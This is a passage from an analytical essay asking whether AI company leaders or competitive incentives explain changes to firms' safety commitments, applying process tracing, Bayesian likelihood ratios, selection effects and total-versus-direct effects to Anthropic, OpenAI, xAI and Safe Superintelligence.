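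The prospectus is also hard to reconcile with the essays in another way. Amodei wrote in September that companies should pursue AI that improves itself "very carefully, if at all". By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors six weeks later that such self-improvement was its core business plan and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. The prospectus is probably the better guide to Anthropic's plans, because the company could be liable for misleading investors.

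In the second essay Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calls it absurdly short. Whether or not he is right about the danger, we can't learn much about the leader from a two-week wait, because an executive who cared only about the share price could accept it too. The embedded evaluators would be a larger concession, but Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that developers have not given them the full access they promised.

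A better test would be a choice in which Amodei's beliefs about safety conflicted with Anthropic's commercial interests. He argues that such conflicts are real, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. His main example is Mythos, a model he says the company held back from February to June 2026, losing much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic began holding back a model in the same month it dropped its promise to pause. Competition alone would be hard-pressed to explain that, but Amodei gave this account in October, when the listing was a month away.

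Amodei's theory of how to make AI safe also makes it harder to find cases where safety and commercial motives conflict. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that Anthropic can pull rivals towards better practices through a "Race to the Top", and that this works better for a leading company. A leader who believes this has a safety reason to do most of what a purely commercial leader would do. The leadership explanation still predicted the delay slightly better than the incentive explanation, because Amodei had publicly asked for something like it beforehand. A much stronger case for the leadership explanation would require evidence of a dated internal decision.

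### OpenAI's competitor clause

Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that a government agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw the licence of a company that broke safety standards. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a version of its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival's release has changed the risks, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman on 8 May 2025 how requiring government approval for AI releases would affect American competitiveness, Altman replied that it would be "disastrous".

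Altman's two appearances are often presented as a reversal, and he did reverse his position on licensing. OpenAI weakened its rule in April 2025, and he explained his new position to the Senate afterwards. We would expect this order from a leader who was responding to incentives. If his 2023 views had determined OpenAI's policy, we would have expected the company to leave the rule unchanged.

In late January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's at a much lower price, and Altman also wrote on X that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. His post came eleven weeks before the new framework and was an accurate sign that OpenAI would become more willing to adjust to competitors. Because Altman was describing his response to a competitor, the post is better evidence that competition influenced OpenAI than that another leader would have acted differently,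 although its timing alone supports the leadership explanation.

The new clause conflicts less with the 2023 testimony than it appears to, because a licensing requirement would have bound OpenAI's rivals too. An unwillingness to be bound alone could also explain why Anthropic had reserved a similar right six months earlier. Because Anthropic made room for weaker safeguards in response to a rival before OpenAI did, it is less likely that Altman started the trend.

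On 30 November 2026, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement calling for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Tech Trenches notes that they set no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. OpenAI had been rewriting its framework since August. If the new version contains a definite limit of this kind, the statement will have predicted the direction of the policy. But California had sued OpenAI over safety two weeks earlier, and the lawsuit could easily prompt both the statement and the limit.

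### Musk and the pause letter

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it. He had incorporated X.AI Corp in Nevada on 9 March, and he announced the company in July. Delouya, Gold and Maruf (2026) report in *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* that OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether he had disclosed his own company when he signed.

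Musk's commercial position predicted the sequence better than his wish for a pause did. From that wish alone, we would not have predicted that he was founding a developer. His company had no model to pause, and a six-month halt at the level of GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while he hired staff and bought chips, so signing did not hold him back and might have helped him.

This doesn't show that he was insincere. He had been warning about AI since at least 2014, long before he had a company to protect from OpenAI, and a person can want everyone to stop while preparing in case they don't. His early warnings are the evidence that he was concerned, and the letter adds very little to them. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* gives his full reply to Amodei's September essay as "Dario is right," which also adds very little because it didn't commit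 xAI to anything.

### Process tracing

The comparisons above are informal examples of process tracing, in which researchers explain a single case by looking for evidence of the steps between a proposed cause and its effect. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished several tests by how much passing or failing them should change our confidence in an explanation. Failing a hoop test rules an explanation out, but passing does little to confirm it. A smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation that passes and only slightly weakens one that fails.

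Whether a leader held a view before the firm decided is a hoop test for the claim that his view caused the policy. Failing it would almost rule out the claim, but passing it would add little support, because most leaders of AI developers would pass. Nearly all of them expressed concern early on. Minutes of a meeting in which the leader overruled colleagues who wanted a different policy would be smoking-gun evidence for the claim. Few firms would release such minutes, so their absence is hardly evidence against it.

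We can express both tests in Bayesian terms. Let L be the claim that the firm would not have made the revision under another plausible leader, and I the claim that its incentives would have produced the revision under any of them. When we find some evidence E,

odds of L after E = odds of L before E × P(E if L is true) / P(E if I is true).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It is above 1 if the evidence is more likely under L, below 1 if it is more likely under I, and 1 if the evidence does not help tell them apart. We turn odds into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds.

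Suppose we start at even odds on L, the hypothesis that the leader's views drove a policy revision, and he publishes an essay defending the revision on the day the firm makes it. We might expect such an essay 90% of the time if L is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The second figure is high because most leaders find principled reasons for what their firms do. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the probability of L rises from 50% to 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%.

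Suppose that the leader had argued for the policy years before the pressure arose, and had lost something by doing so, such as a large investor. We might expect to see this 25% of the time under L and 5% of the time under I. The ratio is 5, and the probability of L rises to 5 / 6, or 83%.

The same calculation shows why the two tests behave differently:

| Test | P(E) if L is true | P(E) if I is true | Probability of L if we find E | If we don't |
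|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |

These inputs are judgements. Nobody has counted how often leaders make costly statements in firms that would have acted the same way without them. If we put that figure at 10% instead of 5%, the ratio falls from 5 to 2.5 and the result from 83% to 71%. The starting odds matter just as much:

| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
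|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 3 | 43% | 75% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 83% | 95% |
| 10 | 71% | 91% | 98% |

Two people who started at 20% and 80% would still disagree after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, but the gap between them would narrow from 60 percentage points to about 40. The calculation is useful mainly because they have to say whether they disagree about the evidence or about what they believed beforehand.

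For Anthropic's training delay, a ratio of about 2 seems reasonable to me only as a guess in the upper middle of the plausible range. It would turn even odds into a 67% probability. *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the essays serve the company's fundraising, which presumably implies a ratio close to 1. For Altman's 2025 testimony and Musk's signature, the ratio is probably a little below 1.

The ratios for a leader's statements can be multiplied together only if each statement is independent evidence. Five independent statements with a ratio of 1.5 each would give 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise the probability from 50% to 88%. Amodei's essays repeat many of the same arguments, so their combined ratio should be far closer to 1.5 than to 7.6. Choosing statements after seeing the revision also overstates the evidence, because a leader who has published hundreds of remarks will nearly always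 have made one that seems to foreshadow what the firm did.

### Records that would be stronger evidence

Internal records would help because they show when a firm decided and what each person involved wanted. Dated drafts could settle whether Anthropic had already removed the pause from version 3.0 when Amodei published his January essay. Board minutes could show whether he proposed the removal, resisted it, or merely approved it.

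According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden some state safety rules. Critics objected, and two days later one of the company's policy staff said it would update that part. In November, Amodei wrote in the second pacing essay that any federal law should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed. Given the leaked draft, criticism looks like at least part of the reason for Anthropic's public position, though the essay alone would look like a simple statement of Amodei's beliefs.

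Records of a leader overruling a colleague are especially valuable. If a leader releases a model against the advice of a colleague who could plausibly have led the firm, we see what two people wanted to do in the same situation, which is close to observing both Y(A, s) and Y(B, s). But the colleague did not have to answer to investors for a delay, and might have decided differently if she had.

Sworn testimony is more reliable than an interview because lying under oath is a crime, but witnesses may still misremember or have an interest in the outcome. The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the company's charitable purpose, produced many hours of testimony in Oakland in April and May 2026. The most relevant came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her saying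 that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no.

This is the trial's closest evidence of an overruling. If Murati would have sent the model to the board, the attempt to avoid the review depended on Altman. The evidence doesn't show why he wanted to avoid it, and pressure to release quickly is an obvious possibility. The episode also wasn't a breach of OpenAI's safety framework. The journalist Keach Hagey had reported a matching episode in 2025 and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released a month before it published its first framework.

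Murati was also less hostile to Altman than this testimony suggests. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board. This supports Helen Toner's account, although Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever said he had considered his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the board dismissed Altman, which makes it less likely that he invented them to justify the dismissal.

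News outlets can misreport even sworn testimony. Khaleej Times reports that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government reports that she accused Musk. The first version is more plausible because she also complained in the same testimony about "Sam saying one thing to one person" and the opposite to another, but anyone assigning a likelihood ratio should use the transcript.

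The trial was poorly suited to answering questions about safety commitments. The judge stopped lawyers from arguing to the jury about whether AI might kill everyone, because the case concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. The testimony that attracted attention covered events up to 2023, well before OpenAI adopted its competitor clause. The court never decided whether the accusations against Altman were true. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May.

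California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is more promising because it directly concerns OpenAI's safety decisions and the state can demand internal documents. Messages showing that Altman refused staff requests for a more secure test environment would support the leadership explanation. If the documents instead show that managers at every level took the same shortcuts to meet a deadline set by a rival's release, it would be much harder to argue that another chief executive would have prevented the attack.

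## How leaders and strategies select each other

Even complete internal records begin after someone has become the leader, so researchers can't fully explain from them why that person leads that firm. Leaders look for a firm whose strategy suits them, or start one. Boards, investors and staff look for leaders who want what they already want. Firms that can't keep pace with the leading developers drop out of the comparison. Each process can make a kind of leader correlate with a kind of conduct even if leaders have no effect on conduct.

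### Leaders who left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever all helped build OpenAI, left, and later founded a competitor. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei says it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and "do a clean experiment". He means that customers and researchers can compare the two companies, and that rivals will copy whatever works.

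Anthropic differed from OpenAI in much more than its leader, so comparing the two is not a clean test of leadership's effect. Fortune (2023) quotes Amodei as saying that he belonged to a group within OpenAI who held certain beliefs more strongly than most people there. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, an essay on an investing blog, about fourteen researchers followed him out. The new company had its own staff, investors and corporate form from the start, and Amodei had helped to choose all three.

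We also can't compare how Amodei ran the two companies, because he never ran OpenAI. He led the work on its GPT-3 model but, according to The Decoder, told an interviewer that people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. He said he left because he no longer trusted the leadership's sincerity. Musk and Sutskever were directors of OpenAI, but neither was its chief executive, so none of the three had the final say at both companies.

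Suppose that two leaders, A and B, can each work with patient or impatient investors, and that they would break these shares of their firm's promises:

| Leader | Patient investors | Impatient investors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 50% |

With the same investors, leader A always breaks 10 percentage points fewer safety commitments than leader B. But A wants to develop AI slowly and finds patient investors, while B wants to move fast and finds impatient ones. A's firm then breaks 20% of its commitments and B's breaks 50%. Two-thirds of that 30-point gap comes from the investors. If A had ended up with the impatient investors and B with the patient ones, A's firm would have broken 40% and B's 30%, so A would have looked worse than B.

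Musk's move from OpenAI to xAI is an example of this sorting. According to OpenAI's account in Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails*, its leaders opposed a structure that would have given him initial control, and he left the board in 2018. He now leads xAI as a division of SpaceX, where he has voting control. If xAI behaves differently from OpenAI, his control may be one reason, but he has it partly because he chose to work where he could get it.

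Sutskever went further in choosing his incentives. Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded in June 2024, plans to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and claims that its business model insulates safety from "short-term commercial pressures". It also plans to advance its systems' abilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so we should not assume that it develops slowly. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the company still had no product, though Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported a month later that one might be close. Sutskever took over as chief executive when Daniel Gross left for Meta in July 2025, according to i-SCOOP's *Safe superintelligence*, but the company has no releases under either chief executive to compare.

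These moves are better evidence of what the founders believed. If Amodei had thought that competition would force any leader to behave the same way, starting another competitor would have made little sense as a way to make AI safer. He had worked at OpenAI and apparently expected a different leader, or a different kind of company, to act differently. But he also had ordinary reasons to found a company, including financial ones, and Anthropic became worth more than a trillion dollars.

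In November 2023, OpenAI's board offered Amodei the job of chief executive and proposed a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach places the offers after Sam Altman's return, but the board had no vacancy by then, so it more likely made them during the four days when Altman was out. Dubach argues that Amodei could not have given up more to show that he meant what he said about safety. I think the refusal is a weaker signal than that, since he would have been taking over a company whose staff were demanding Altman's return. If he had accepted, we could have watched him lead OpenAI with its existing products, investors and most of its staff. That would have been very nearly Y(B, s), but we can't observe it because he preferred the company he had built to suit himself.

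### Leaders whom others chose for their strategy

The offer to Amodei also shows the company selecting its leader. OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive and approached Amodei, who was known for his concern about safety. The staff wanted Altman, whose strategy they were already carrying out, and they got him back. If the board had prevailed and OpenAI had become more cautious, Amodei would probably have received the credit, even though the directors had wanted someone like him before he arrived. Fee and colleagues found that boards seem to pick executives for the changes those executives will make, which suggests that this kind of selection is common.

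Leaders also select the staff who later support or resist them. In the Lex Fridman interview, Amodei said he would rather have 100 very able people who all believed in Anthropic's mission than 1,000 people of whom only 200 did. Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 800 in seven or eight months, and he said it had then slowed its hiring to stay selective. If he succeeded and a less careful leader replaced him, many of the staff might resist or leave, and the new leader might have to keep most of the old practices. In that case, replacing Amodei today would change little, even though choosing him as a founder had changed a great deal.

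Investors also choose which leaders and strategies to back. Safe Superintelligence describes its "team, investors, and business model" as aligned with its goal, and Nvidia bought a substantial stake before the company had a product to sell. Anthropic's investors had clear notice of who would be in charge. Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus as warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Some may have wanted a cautious company, and others may have expected its caution to cost them very little, but we can't infer their motives from the price. Either way, investors who strongly disliked Amodei's approach could buy something else, so he faces less shareholder opposition than he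 would if his shareholders were chosen at random.

A leader's allies can also help choose the people who will judge him. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic uses an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on the committee for nominations and corporate governance. The independent trust still elects four of the seven directors. But if the board and the chief executive agree about safety, we can't tell from that alone which of them persuaded the other, or whether they already agreed.

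### Firms that drop out

The third process can produce a difference between cautious and racing leaders' records even if leaders don't affect whether firms keep their promises. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 25 have each combination of leader (cautious or racing) and funding (rich or poor). Only funding affects whether these firms keep their promises. Rich firms break 20% of their promises and poor firms break 60%. At the start, firms with cautious leaders and firms with racing leaders therefore both break 40% on average.

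Now suppose that developing AI slowly is expensive, because a firm has to pay its staff and suppliers while its rivals win the customers. Only rich firms can afford this, so the 25 firms that are both cautious and poor close or stop building advanced models.

| Leader | Rich firms | Poor firms at the start | Average breach rate at the start | Poor firms that survive | Average breach rate of survivors |
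|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 25 | 25 | 40% | 0 | 20% |
| Racing | 25 | 25 | 40% | 25 | 40% |

Among the surviving firms, those with cautious leaders break half as large a share of their promises as the others do. The leaders don't cause this difference, since replacing any leader in the table would change nothing. Someone who studied all 75 survivors would wrongly conclude that leaders cause it, even with a respectable sample and a clear result.

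The effect is smaller if some of the cautious, poor firms survive. If a share s of them do, the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, is

20 × (1 − s) / (1 + s).

With five survivors out of 25, s is 0.2 and the gap is about 13 points. With 15 survivors, the gap is 5 points, and it disappears only if all 25 survive. The error can also go in the opposite direction. If lawsuits instead ruined the poor firms that race, the surviving racers would average 20% and the cautious firms 40%, so caution would seem to cause broken promises.

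In the example, comparing only the rich firms gives the right answer, because both groups break 20% of their commitments. There are too few real developers to do this well. Even with more of them, we couldn't observe how a cautious leader behaves when the money runs out, because no cautious, poor firm is left. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal, so its decision to delay a training run is evidence about a cautious leader with plenty of money.

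Keeping pace has become very expensive. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, almost all of them for computing and infrastructure, come to roughly $895.4 billion, according to The Tech Portal, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within twelve months. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites figures from The Economist showing that 29 new AI laboratories founded over two years had raised $23 billion between them. The amount Anthropic owes within twelve months is about three times that total.

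Fewer than 35% of those laboratories had released anything commercial. Most of the others are not failures, and several were founded to work on safety, but they will hardly appear in a comparison of breach records because a developer that releases nothing has no promises about releases to keep or break. Safe Superintelligence is missing for this reason, although Sutskever's views would make it one of the more interesting firms to include.

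Researchers usually account for firms that drop out by listing all the firms at the start and following every one. The companies that made the White House commitments in 2023 form one such list. They include Inflection, which has since stopped building the most powerful models. Following them would show whether cautious firms drop out more often than others, but not how the firms that left would have behaved under pressure if they had stayed. It would also miss any firm that was never founded because no investor would fund its plans.

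### Total and direct effects

Founders often choose their firm's funding and corporate form, which we have so far treated as separate from the leader. A corporate form that a founder chose is a mediator of the founder's influence. We then have to decide whether to attribute the form's consequences to the founder, and either answer is reasonable.

Write M(A) for the corporate form that founder A would choose and M(B) for the form B would choose. Y(A, M(A)) is the firm's conduct with A in charge and A's chosen form, keeping the rest of the situation the same. The total effect of having A instead of B is

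Y(A, M(A)) − Y(B, M(B)).

It includes everything that follows from the choice of founder, including what the form does. The direct effect compares the two leaders under the same form, m:

Y(A, m) − Y(B, m).

Suppose the possible forms are an ordinary company and one whose board answers to an independent trust, and that the firm would break these shares of its promises:

| Founder | Trust | Ordinary company |
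|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 35% |
| B | 30% | 45% |

A would choose the trust and B the ordinary company. The total effect is 20 − 45, or −25 points, so the share of promises the firm breaks is 25 points lower because A founded it. The direct effect is −10 points under either legal form. The other 15 points of the reduction come from A choosing the trust instead of the ordinary company.

A researcher who compares only firms with the same form will estimate A's effect at 10 points, which leaves out any influence A had by choosing the trust. One who ignores the form will estimate it at 25 points, crediting A with the trust's effect as well. The second estimate is correct only if B would have chosen an ordinary company. If the investors would have insisted on a trust whoever was in charge, A's total effect is just 10 points.

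The total effect matters to an investor deciding which founder to back, while a board considering replacing A with B next month needs the direct effect, because the trust will still be there. If B could later abolish the trust, the effect of replacing A would grow from 10 points towards 25.

A company's form can also change how much the leader matters. If the trust were strict enough to hold B to 22%, the direct effect would be 2 points under the trust but still 10 in an ordinary company. We therefore have to specify the form when we give a direct effect.

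Controlling for the form can also introduce a new error. Suppose B's firm has a trust only because its unusually careful staff demanded one, and such staff lower its breach rate by 10 points whatever the form. B's firm then breaks 20% of its promises, the same as A's. Anyone who compares these two trust-controlled firms will conclude that the leaders are equally careful. The comparison hides the true difference of 10 points because B would not have had a trust without the careful staff.

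To estimate a leader's total effect, we should control for what the firm was like before the leader arrived, but not for anything the leader changed later. This works reasonably well for Satya Nadella, who took over Microsoft when it was nearly 40 years old, but badly for founders, because hardly anything about the firm existed before them.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's corporate form is a mediator. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that work on the trust began when the company was founded and that the trust's power over the board would grow over time. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company first became a public benefit corporation and then added the trust through a special class of shares.

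If we control for Anthropic's trust when comparing the company with OpenAI, we leave out whatever Amodei achieved by helping to create it. Without that control, we credit him with the whole trust, although several of Anthropic's six other founders might have set up something similar without him.

How much this matters depends on what the trust does, and it may not have done much so far. The trust was already in place when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". According to Lichtenberg, its four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. If the trust hardly affects whether Anthropic keeps its commitments, almost none of Amodei's influence on that passes through it, and his total and direct effects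 are about the same on this count. The trust could still matter in a future crisis.

The direct effect is hard to define here because the founders are themselves part of the company's form. The seven founders jointly hold their majority of the votes through a single share. If the board replaced Amodei as chief executive, he would still be one of the seven. His successor would have to work with him, and might make fewer changes than if he had left the company completely.

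That share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL, the board then splits into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms. Anthropic will then depend much more on the trust, but the trust's effect will be hard to isolate because most of the founders and all of their special votes will be gone. If the company starts to break more promises, the loss of either could be the reason.

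### OpenAI's nonprofit origin

OpenAI's founders argued about its form in emails later released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces one from May 2015 in which Altman suggested that the technology could belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit". By November he was planning a nonprofit in Delaware. Its bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

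Musk replied, in an email OpenAI has since published, that the structure didn't seem optimal. He thought that paying people with both a nonprofit salary and stock in Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman then ran, would confuse their incentives. He suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it. We shouldn't make too much of one email, though. NBC Bay Area quotes a later message in which Greg Brockman wrote that Musk had said a nonprofit was definitely right early on.

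These emails matter for estimating Altman's total effect. If he did more than Musk to make OpenAI a nonprofit, he deserves some of the credit for whatever restraint its nonprofit board imposed, including the power it used to dismiss him in 2023. His total effect also includes his part in the 2025 restructuring. Someone who holds the corporate form constant will leave out both, and may underestimate how much difference Altman made.

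We also need to ask what Musk would have done in Altman's place. OpenAI claims in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk agreed in 2017 to a for-profit structure as its next step, that negotiations ended when the others refused to give him full control, and that they rejected his offer to merge OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI was fighting him in court when it published this, and it chose which documents to quote. But if the account is right, OpenAI would have acquired a for-profit business under either man, probably because both thought it needed more money than donors would give. Having Altman rather than Musk in charge would then have made little difference to whether OpenAI sought profit, but perhaps a large difference to who could overrule its leader.

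Altman's effect also depends on the date from which we measure it. If we ask how OpenAI would differ had someone else led it from 2015, its nonprofit form is a mediator. If we ask what would have happened had Emmett Shear stayed on as chief executive in November 2023, the nonprofit form is part of the situation both men inherited. The 2025 restructuring is a mediator in both cases, since Shear might not have wanted it.

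Musk asked the court to remove Altman and to unwind the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He sought both because he blamed Altman for the restructuring. If he had won, OpenAI would have changed its leader and its corporate form together, and nobody could have told from its later conduct which change had mattered.

### Responsibility for chosen incentives

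Separating a leader's direct effect from the effect of incentives may seem to excuse founders too easily for pressures they helped create. Anthropic took on its $895.4 billion of commitments while Amodei was in charge. If the need to pay for them pushes the company to release a model too early, he can hardly treat that pressure as outside his control. The same goes for competition. Altman suggested in 2015 that, if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Amodei, Musk and Sutskever each later started another competitor. All four helped to create the race that AI companies now give as a reason for weakening their promises.

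This is a good objection if we are asking who is to blame. A person who knowingly creates an incentive to behave badly is at least partly responsible for the bad behaviour, provided he could foresee it and had a real alternative. Sutskever's company suggests that founders have alternatives, although we won't know how well his alternative works until the company has a product to sell.

But we can't infer from responsibility what would happen if someone else took over. Amodei's successor would inherit the same contracts and have to pay for them, even if she wouldn't have signed them. In the earlier example, B chose the ordinary company and may be to blame for all 25 points of extra broken promises. If the board replaces B with A but keeps the company's form, the rate of broken promises falls from 45% to 35%. The remaining 15 points stay until someone changes the form too.

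If courts, investors or the public hold founders responsible for the incentives they create, later founders may choose theirs more carefully, and their firms may behave better as a result. This would do little to change a company that has already signed its contracts, but it could make more difference to new laboratories, many of which have not yet sold anything.
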